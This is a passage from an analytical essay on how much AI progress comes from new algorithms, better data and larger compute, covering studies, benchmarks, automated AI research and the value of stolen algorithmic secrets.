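Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead fixed the height of the curve at a single FLOP, far outside the data, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The total has also changed between versions of the work. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930×, about twice the present figure, in their abstract for ICML 2026, a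 machine-learning conference.

The statistical error in the slopes is small, at most 0.001. The LSTM's settings are a likelier source of error, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The team did improve theirs by removing dropout, which older recipes used to prevent memorising. This lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test. They also checked that a two-layer version did worse than the single layer they used.

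The 88% share is more robust than the 3,360× total. If everything else stays at 2.6×, the two large ideas account for about 85% of a 485× total and 91% of a 35,860× total. Using the 2.7× from individual runs instead of 1.33× lowers the share to about 81%. But the share covers only the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues included, and the total for those innovations falls short of the historical estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many minor changes or an error in the slopes could explain the gap.

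Mixture-of-experts, one of the supposedly small items, may also be large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of it, one estimating a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Replacing the 2× estimate with 7× would raise the total to about 12,000× and add a third large idea.

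### The same models, growing at 63% or not at all

If gains grow with compute, a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. Compared with LSTMs, the models become about 63% more efficient each year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases. Compared with ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

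In this example, nobody invents anything after the first model. An observer who measured progress relative to an LSTM would still see efficiency rise exponentially, and might conclude that researchers were making a steady stream of discoveries. The estimated gain from past progress is much smaller when compute is held fixed. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought estimates a cumulative gain of 21,400× with compute budgets growing as they actually did, and 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155× also comes from the Transformer.

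Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), arguing that the eight-month halving time Ho and colleagues found is mostly an artefact of their method. One commenter objected that the data include models of different dates and sizes, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistics should show no progress. The objection is right in principle, but the commenter conceded that dates and compute rise together so closely in those data that the results are very noisy. When the two are so closely correlated, a growing return on an old idea can look like a new idea in a fitted model.

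### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's accounting

Amodei, by contrast, says that companies find many compute multipliers, from 1.2× upwards, which suggests a constant supply of ideas of all sizes. He cites an estimate his team published in 2020 that put progress at 1.68× a year, and guesses that the rate in early 2025 was about 4×.

Byrnes thinks methods alone cannot have improved this fast. Improvement of 4× a year compounds to about 16,000× over seven years, and he thinks even a generous reading of Amodei's claim implies at least 3,000×. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's advice. He allows 2× or 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for tricks they did not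 cover.

Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods let models handle much longer passages, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Engineers also keep adapting training to new hardware, and he suspects that people count the gains from this work twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more and finds that communication delays have cut this to 40%. Its engineers restore the 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× gain, but an outsider sees only more chips running as efficiently as before. Multiplying the 1.5× by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice. Figures that a commenter collected fit this account. Google's PaLM trained at 46% of peak speed in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 38% to 43% in 2024.

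Several readers thought Byrnes had been unfair to Amodei, who was guessing at the current rate and did not say it had held for seven years. Amodei's wording also leaves open whether his 4× includes cheaper hardware. If it does, and hardware improves by 30% a year, as Byrnes assumes, then everything else contributes about 3× a year, which would still compound to around 2,000× over seven years.

Another commenter listed methods that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, drawn from recent models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The commenter credited one of them, an optimizer called Muon, with a gain of about 2× on its own. A co-author replied that the Gundlach study stops in 2023 and that these later methods matter. Byrnes first estimated the gain since 2018 at 3× to 5×, then raised his estimate to 10× after comments like these.

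Amodei can also see the methods Anthropic keeps secret. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, relies on public work and would miss a secret multiplier of any size. But outsiders can't check Amodei's list or tell how many of its items would hold up when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues combined four gains, they found that most of the benefit disappeared.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600× less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and other combinations would fit just as well. The check therefore shows that training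 costs can fall 600× without algorithms becoming hundreds of times better, but it cannot show how large each factor was.

### The case for data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge argues that better data produced much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. He sees few recent changes in method that had a large effect. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", in which developers continue pretraining on more carefully chosen text, and he thinks both depend heavily on their datasets. He points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. He attributes this to larger datasets that match the skills people test. Developers pay heavily for such data, and he says Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell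 human-made training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. He expected it to be the data. Thirteen months later, in September 2026, Patel and Han published a small version of this experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two from scratch, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Since losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0× gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

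Patel and Han report that changing the data and the recipe together brought 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, which is less than the 44× that comes from multiplying the two separate gains. How much of the 15× is due to data depends on which change comes first. If the data changes first, it brings 12× and the new recipe adds only 1.25×. If the recipe changes first, it brings 3.7× and the data adds about 4×. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the combined gain. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But those scores come from a single compute budget, with one run for each combination, and the result does not carry over to the compute multipliers.

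Patel and Han's result conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' than it seems to. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so their figures can't include its contribution. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a single dataset, so their figures can't include gains from better data. Patel and Han's result is therefore good evidence that data mattered more than published recipes after 2019 for small models on those benchmarks, but it doesn't show how data compares with the Transformer.

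Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one can absorb a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues note another study, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which the best new dataset gave a claimed 10× gain, although most older web datasets were within 3× of one another.

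The choice of benchmarks also matters. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward ordinary web prose. Patel and Han also left out synthetic text and material written by experts, which are central to Millidge's case. So their figure for data could as easily be too low as too high at the frontier.

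In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the ablation study, raises his own reservations. He looks at Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, which matched the original's accuracy on one benchmark with as little as a tenth of the text. Part of this gain came from how the data was used, since OpenAI seems to have gone over a small dataset about ten times, whereas Karpathy went over a larger, better-sized one once. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for a gain of 2× to 4×. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

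Epoch AI considers data important but doubts that it explains all the progress, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic text still find very rapid gains. However, it also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than ideas that help only as compute grows.

Part of the dispute is about what to classify as better data and what to classify as a better algorithm. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself. Those games were its training data, but a better algorithm produced them. Similarly, a company that invents a good way to generate synthetic training text for language models has made an algorithmic advance whose output is a dataset.

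### Many small steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

Hundreds of small gains are hard to see in published models because developers change many things at once. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, records them one at a time. Participants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on fixed text as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

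Gundlach used the AI model Claude to sort the records by type of innovation. Changes to the network's design contributed the most. Using the hardware better, without changing the number of operations, contributed only about 1.1×, though the starting code was already well optimised. He treats the first entry as a stand-in for 2019 methods, so the total of about 30× works out to roughly 1.6× a year.

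METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated in July 2026 what the human effort had cost. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to assess the work behind every record. The first 18 or so records brought the time down to about three minutes, and each 1% cut in the time cost around $200 of labour. Most of them imported or adapted techniques that others had already developed. From January 2025 onwards, participants relied more on their own inventions, and each 1% took about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500. These later records cut the time by another 57%, but no single record contributed more than 8%.

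In this later stage, progress came in many small steps. Sixty-four records, averaging about 1.3% each, together made training 2.3 times as fast. The cost of each further 1% improvement stayed about the same throughout, which surprised METR because the easy improvements should run out first. METR considers its cost figures very rough and probably too low, partly because they leave out the research that participants borrowed. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

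Some of the contest's gains may not transfer to larger models. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, says some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, and participants can tune their code to one exact target. Yet the contest produced Muon, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as large as the contest's, the accumulated gains were almost as large as at the original scale. None of the innovations showed an advantage that grew with scale, as the Transformer's does over the LSTM.

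Estimates of the gain from new methods since about 2019, leaving out the Transformer and better data, are as follows.

| Source | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, from the ablation study | 2019–2023 | 2.85× |
| Patel and Han, published recipes | 2019–2025 | 3.7× |
| Byrnes, rough accounting | 2018–early 2026 | about 10× |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | 2019 methods to 2026 | about 30× |

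The speedrun gives the largest figure partly because it rewards tuning to a single goal and includes methods too recent for the first two rows. Gundlach also thinks the ablation study missed some innovations between 2019 and 2023. The speedrun's rate implies about 6.8× over that period. Even 30× in seven years is well below Amodei's 4× a year, which would reach 30× in about two and a half years. All the estimates except Byrnes's come from small-scale experiments. All four cover only pretraining, so they leave out the kinds of progress that have mattered most since 2024.

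### Reasoning models as a recent large idea

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1. They based the estimate on how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. On graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems, the early reasoning models had an advantage equivalent to about 10× more pretraining compute.

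That is as large as Byrnes's estimate for all changes to the core algorithm since 2018, and it came from the first versions of a single new approach. But part of the gain comes from extra computation that users pay for each time the model answers. The three tests also suit the method unusually well because their answers are easy to check. Amodei, who reported large gains on the same kinds of task, considers reasoning a paradigm shift and leaves it out of his list of compute multipliers.

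It is unknown whether the 10× gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage did. Forethought thinks it probably does. A model too weak to solve any of the problems has no successes to learn from, and small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Millidge makes the related point about data that this kind of training began to work once pretrained models could get some answers right unaided. An experiment like the one on the LSTM and the Transformer would be much harder to run here, because reasoning training comes last, after several earlier stages that also affect the result. Nobody has yet published a curve showing how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute.

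## Can insights be found without scale, and will further progress need new ones?

Google researchers invented the Transformer with very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculates that training every model for the original paper, including the ablations, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. GPT-3's training took nearly 8,000 times as much. If ideas this valuable take so little compute to find, a small compute budget need not prevent discoveries, and a government that restricts a rival's chips may do little to slow the rival's researchers.

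### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second.

An innovation can take very little total computation to develop and still require a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking that the result is unchanged doesn't require training a whole model. But several of them are useful only on a large cluster. One method for splitting training across chips was tested on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

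Among the innovations that did use substantial compute, the FLOP required grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year. Chips' compute per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 technique in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, more than it took to train GPT-3.

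Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. They could have developed about half under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. But imposing both caps would block more innovations than either would alone, because at least five of the nine that used almost no FLOP needed more hardware than eight H100s.

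"About half" also gives every innovation the same weight. The Transformer is one of those that needed little compute, so measured by value, more than half of past progress might still have happened under the caps. Compute requirements are rising, though. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with substantial experiments will need 10^24 FLOP, which is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

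Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, which probably account for much of the compute used in research, and mostly leave out later tests at larger scale. Every innovation on the list had already been used in a large model, so someone with a large budget had decided to trust it. On the other hand, researchers short of compute might have managed with less than these papers used.

### Why a good idea can look bad in a small test

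In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the most valuable advances depend on compute. The University of Chicago team sorted seven innovations into those that depend on scale and those that help about equally at any scale. They used published results to estimate the gains, then tested five of the seven on two small models, with 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table leaves out FlashAttention, which saves time but not operations.

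| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Measured at 50 million | Measured at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | scale-dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | scale-dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | scale-dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | scale-dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
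| Rotary position embedding | similar at any scale | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | similar at any scale | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |

Sparse attention processes each token using only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, mainly when the model is answering. Both made the smaller model less efficient but left the larger model's efficiency roughly unchanged. A laboratory that had tested only the smaller model would have rejected both ideas.

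These experiments are weak evidence for the general claim. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither scale-dependent method is reported as beating the baseline. That conflicts with the published losses for sparse attention, which reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 against 3.542) and so should have a gain of at least 1× under the team's own definition. The combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention, which is supposedly independent of scale, fell from 3.48× in the smaller model to 1.80× in the larger one. Mixture-of-experts counts as scale-dependent partly because developers mostly use it in their largest models.

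Still, misleading small tests are a real problem because laboratories use them to choose ideas. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who describes how researchers there test many ideas at small scale, move those that work to medium scale, and take the best into larger experiments. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would break even at 10^19 FLOP and be eight times as efficient at 10^22, but first-round tests at 10^18 would eliminate it.

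Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing slopes across several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, though slopes from small runs don't reliably predict the results of large ones. Small tests can also make ideas look better than they are at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas, such as reasoning training, would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2.

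The Transformer's advantage was easy to spot. In its first paper, it matched the best rival translation systems using between a fiftieth and a twentieth of their compute. But nobody could know from those experiments how far the advantage would grow.

### Inventing, proving and profiting

Barnett's result is compatible with that of Sanderson and colleagues because inventing an idea, proving that it works and benefiting fully from it take different amounts of compute. Inventing the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A frontier training run that uses it now takes more than 10^26 FLOP, over two million times as much. Barnett mainly measured the compute needed for invention, while the large gains that Sanderson and colleagues describe come when somebody applies an idea at scale.

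Proving that an idea works takes more compute than finding it but less than making full use of it. Barnett's list includes fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to fill gaps in a text as well as continue it. The original team used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP on it, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test it again. Rotary embedding took about 10^20 FLOP to invent, and a later adjustment for longer passages took around a hundred times more. A developer under a tight compute cap could therefore find many of the same ideas as a leader, but have trouble telling which will last and benefit much less from those that do.

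Sanderson and colleagues point out that a company with more compute can run more small experiments at once and automate more of its search for ideas, so it may also find more of the ideas that work at any scale.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is betting on new ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent by his estimate to about two of today's. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only because people confirmed its value at higher and higher levels of compute, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer.

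Sutskever agreed about the history, but thought SSI's $3 billion would go further than it seemed, because its rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also argued that showing a truly different idea works does not require the largest possible scale. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever's argument works for an idea with a large and early advantage, as the Transformer had, but much less well for one that starts slightly behind.

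### Will present methods be enough?

Many people who work on AI expect today's language models to keep improving until they match and then exceed people at nearly everything. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of those working on AI safety and governance think this way. (He adds that most of them would admit, if asked, that important changes in method are possible, but answer every other question as though none were coming.)

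The argument that further progress needs no new ideas, or at least none bigger than those the industry already produces, rests mainly on trends. Adding compute, data and training tasks has kept working, and when returns on pretraining seemed to weaken, developers expanded reinforcement learning. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. If this continues, it expects systems in 2027 that can do work which takes a person weeks. But one cannot tell from the trend alone when it might end.

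Sutskever doubts that scaling up current methods will be enough. Pretraining will run out of text, and reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute to generate long attempts at a problem, while the model learns relatively little from each one. He thinks a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. His main objection is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. He thinks this explains why models can score so well on difficult tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and bring back the first.

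He later clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing, The Decoder (2025) reports. He has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them because, he says, not all machine-learning ideas can now be discussed freely. Outsiders therefore can't judge his most important claim.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects language models more completely. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes instead a system that learns a model of the world largely by observation, predicts the consequences of its actions in abstract terms and uses the predictions to plan. He thinks people can learn to drive in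 about ten hours of practice because they have such a model.

Sutskever thinks the driving example proves less than it seems to, because evolution may have given people excellent vision and movement. Mathematics and programming are better evidence, since evolution had no time to prepare people for them. People still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs, which suggests to him that people have a better general learning method.

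Byrnes takes this line of thought furthest, arguing that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that the human brain proves it exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar repeating units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. With that one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets. If somebody discovers how the brain learns, Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough to train a system of human ability from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. One H100 running at 40% of peak speed would take about nine days to perform a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

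In this scenario, inventing a new approach, proving that it works and profiting from it would all take few resources. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training. He thinks all of this is perhaps 5 to 25 years away.

An obvious objection is that somebody should already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for decades, and that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These examples show that a late discovery is possible, but they do less to answer another objection, that incomplete versions of the algorithm would already be useful, so companies would notice them and spend heavily on improving them long before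 one small team finished it. His compute figure also depends on his own reading of what the brain computes, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works.

Human-level AI could be near even if it needs a new idea. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. It argues that the timing depends on how big a new paradigm AI needs. If the missing idea is about as big a step as reasoning training was, it could arrive within a few years. The shrinking gaps between the listed discoveries are weaker evidence of accelerating progress than they look, because recent steps seem larger to people who have just lived through them. Learning from human feedback, for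 example, was a smaller change than the neural network.

### What the 2025–2026 benchmark results can settle

Scores on two difficult benchmarks have risen sharply since Sutskever's and Byrnes's forecasts. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to Astra's 97.6%.

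These results refute predictions that progress on such tasks would stall in 2025, or that this line of systems was years away from learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment. They barely weaken Sutskever's position, because he expected improvement to continue and objected that high test scores don't carry over to ordinary work. Neither benchmark comes close to testing Byrnes's standard, which is that an AI system should found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. LeCun can likewise reply that puzzles on a screen are not the physical world, although sceptics have fewer tasks left to point to than a year ago.

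We also can't tell from the scores whether scale or insight was responsible. The models' compute, training data and reinforcement learning all changed between March and September, and the developers published too little to separate their effects. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the 62.7% came from its standard harness, and the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's weights, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 in July and Astra on the standard harness.

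The FrontierMath comparison has a different flaw, which is that the 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. The corrections can't explain a rise that large.

Sudden jumps in a benchmark needn't come from sudden advances, either. Scores stay near 0% until a model's ability reaches the range that the problems cover, then climb quickly. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose fairly steadily between September 2024 and September 2026, by about 14 points a year. To separate the effects of scale and insight, a developer would have to train one model with 2026 methods and 2025 compute, and another with 2025 methods and 2026 compute. The large developers could run a small version of that experiment,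 but none has published one.

### AI systems as a source of ideas

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which could change how many ideas developers have and how quickly they test them. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. Claude's share of the code is also a poor measure of its share of the ideas, because a researcher can have the idea and leave all the programming to Claude.

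OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

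An independent study found a similar division of labour. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and the models are improving quickly. For now, there is stronger evidence that AI systems speed up the testing of ideas than that they supply good ones.

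Faster testing would help most with ideas that show their value in small experiments. Dean hopes that automation will let Google explore ideas 100 times faster, with researchers only steering the search. Sanderson and colleagues expect it to work especially well for innovations that help at every scale, since each test takes little compute. Scale-dependent innovations are harder because they need larger experiments. With 10^25 FLOP for experiments, a company could run 250,000 projects the size of the original Transformer paper, but only about 100 at 10^23 FLOP, roughly what the Chinchilla team used. Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not overcome this limit unless they find ways to learn more from smaller tests.

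Epoch AI's Anson Ho applies this to the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate. Forecasters often express the returns to research as a number r, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI does the research and r is above 1, progress speeds up. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks some of them start from too low a rate of past progress, which makes r too small, but also include gains that came from running old ideas at larger scale rather than from researchers' work, which makes r too large.

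Ho leans towards the view that compute strongly limits progress, but he sees two possible ways around this. AI researchers might find many ideas that work at any scale, or a few that scale much better than today's. They might also produce better training data, such as new practice environments for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on ever larger training runs. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme case in which automated research improves efficiency 100,000-fold in one year.

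## How much is a stolen idea worth under each view?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying probably matters more if the scaling hypothesis, the claim that present techniques need only larger networks, is false. Simple, abstract ideas are the easiest things to pass on, so if AI still needs a few of them, one informant could give a rival an idea it lacks. If AI needs only bigger training runs, a stolen idea would not give a rival the hardware or the willingness to spend that keeps the leader ahead.

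Even if scale drives progress, the leader still knows things worth stealing, according to the study. Ideas about which data to use, how to process it and how to assemble enough computing power could be easy to pass on and matter a great deal. Spies can also pass on engineering detail, as they did from the atomic bomb programme, though it fills many more pages. If governments restrict the chip trade further, the details of electrical engineering, materials science and industrial processes will probably become worth stealing too, according to the study.

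But a thief gains what the leader has and the thief lacks, which may be quite different from what drives the field as a whole. If every developer published its methods, ideas could account for nearly all progress and there would still be nothing to steal. Compute could also drive most of the field's progress while one unpublished method puts a company ahead of a competitor with the same budget. We therefore can't judge what a theft is worth from estimates of scale's share of past progress, and need to know what the particular lead consists of.

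### A 30-fold lead, measured in months

Suppose a leader has 30 times as much effective compute (E = A × C) as a rival. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cite growth of about 3× a year in the efficiency of methods and 5× a year in the training compute of frontier models. Together these make E grow about 15× a year. The rival's lag is the time since the leader was where the rival is now:

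lag in months = 12 × ln(E of leader / E of rival) / ln(15)

For a 30-fold lead, this comes to about 15 months. The compute and methods parts of the lead add on a logarithmic scale, so each accounts for its own share of those months.

If the leader has 10 times the rival's compute and methods 3 times as efficient, a rival that steals every method saves about 5 months. It remains 10 months behind because it still has a tenth of the compute. If the leader instead has 3 times the compute and methods 10 times as efficient, the same theft saves about 10 months and leaves the rival 5 months behind. The thesis holds in this example, but the theft removes a third of the lag even when most of the lead comes from compute.

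The result does not depend heavily on RAND's rates. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei said that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 4× a year, while developers' spending rises about 10×. For a rival exactly one year behind the leader in both methods and compute, stealing every method saves 4.9 months at RAND's rates and 4.5 months at Amodei's, if his spending figure is used for compute. Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year for methods, combined with RAND's 5× for compute, gives about 7 months.

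At the same event, Amodei warned that foreign spies may be taking "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". That sum is large partly because training runs are expensive, so it doesn't show that ideas matter more than scale. A method that cuts the cost of a $1 billion run by a tenth saves $100 million, but it is a gain of only 1.11×, worth about two weeks of lead in the model above. The same method is worth $1 million to a rival with $10 million to spend. Scale therefore raises a secret's dollar value while reducing the share of a lead that secrets can explain.

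### When the thief gets less than the full gain

The model assumes that a method gives the thief the same gain as the leader, which doesn't hold for scale-dependent innovations. Suppose the gain from the leader's methods doubles with every tenfold increase in the user's compute, roughly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute then gets 1.5× from methods that give the leader 3×, and saves less than 2 months. A thief with a third of the leader's compute gets about 7× from methods that give the leader 10×, and saves nearly 9 months. Such innovations widen the difference between the two cases, because the rival with less compute also gains less from what it steals. Restricting chips can therefore make secrets less useful to a thief, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on materials and on information might reinforce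 each other in this way.

Some of the leader's efficiency may not transfer. It may depend on settings that suit the leader's own hardware, on judgement its staff cannot write down, or on a dataset far larger than any description of it. If half of the methods lead transfers, measured on a logarithmic scale, the savings also halve.

| What the thief gets | Months saved: lead of 10× compute, 3× methods | Months saved: lead of 3× compute, 10× methods |
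|---|---|---|
| The full gain from every method | 5 | 10 |
| A gain that depends on its own compute | 2 | 9 |
| Half of the methods lead | 2.5 | 5 |

Rediscovery limits how long the saving lasts. If the rival would have found or read about the leader's methods within six months anyway, a theft that moves it ten months forward keeps it ahead of where it would have been for only those six months. After that, the rival is where it would have been without the theft, apart from whatever it did with the head start. The head start could still matter if the rival began an expensive training run during those six months.

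Continuing access to the leader's methods is worth more than a single theft. Suppose the leader improves its methods 3× a year and the rival, working alone, manages 2×. After a single complete theft, the gap in methods grows 1.5× a year and reaches about 3.4× in three years, or 5 months of lead, so the rival has to steal again to close it. With continuing access, the gap stays closed and the two differ only in compute.

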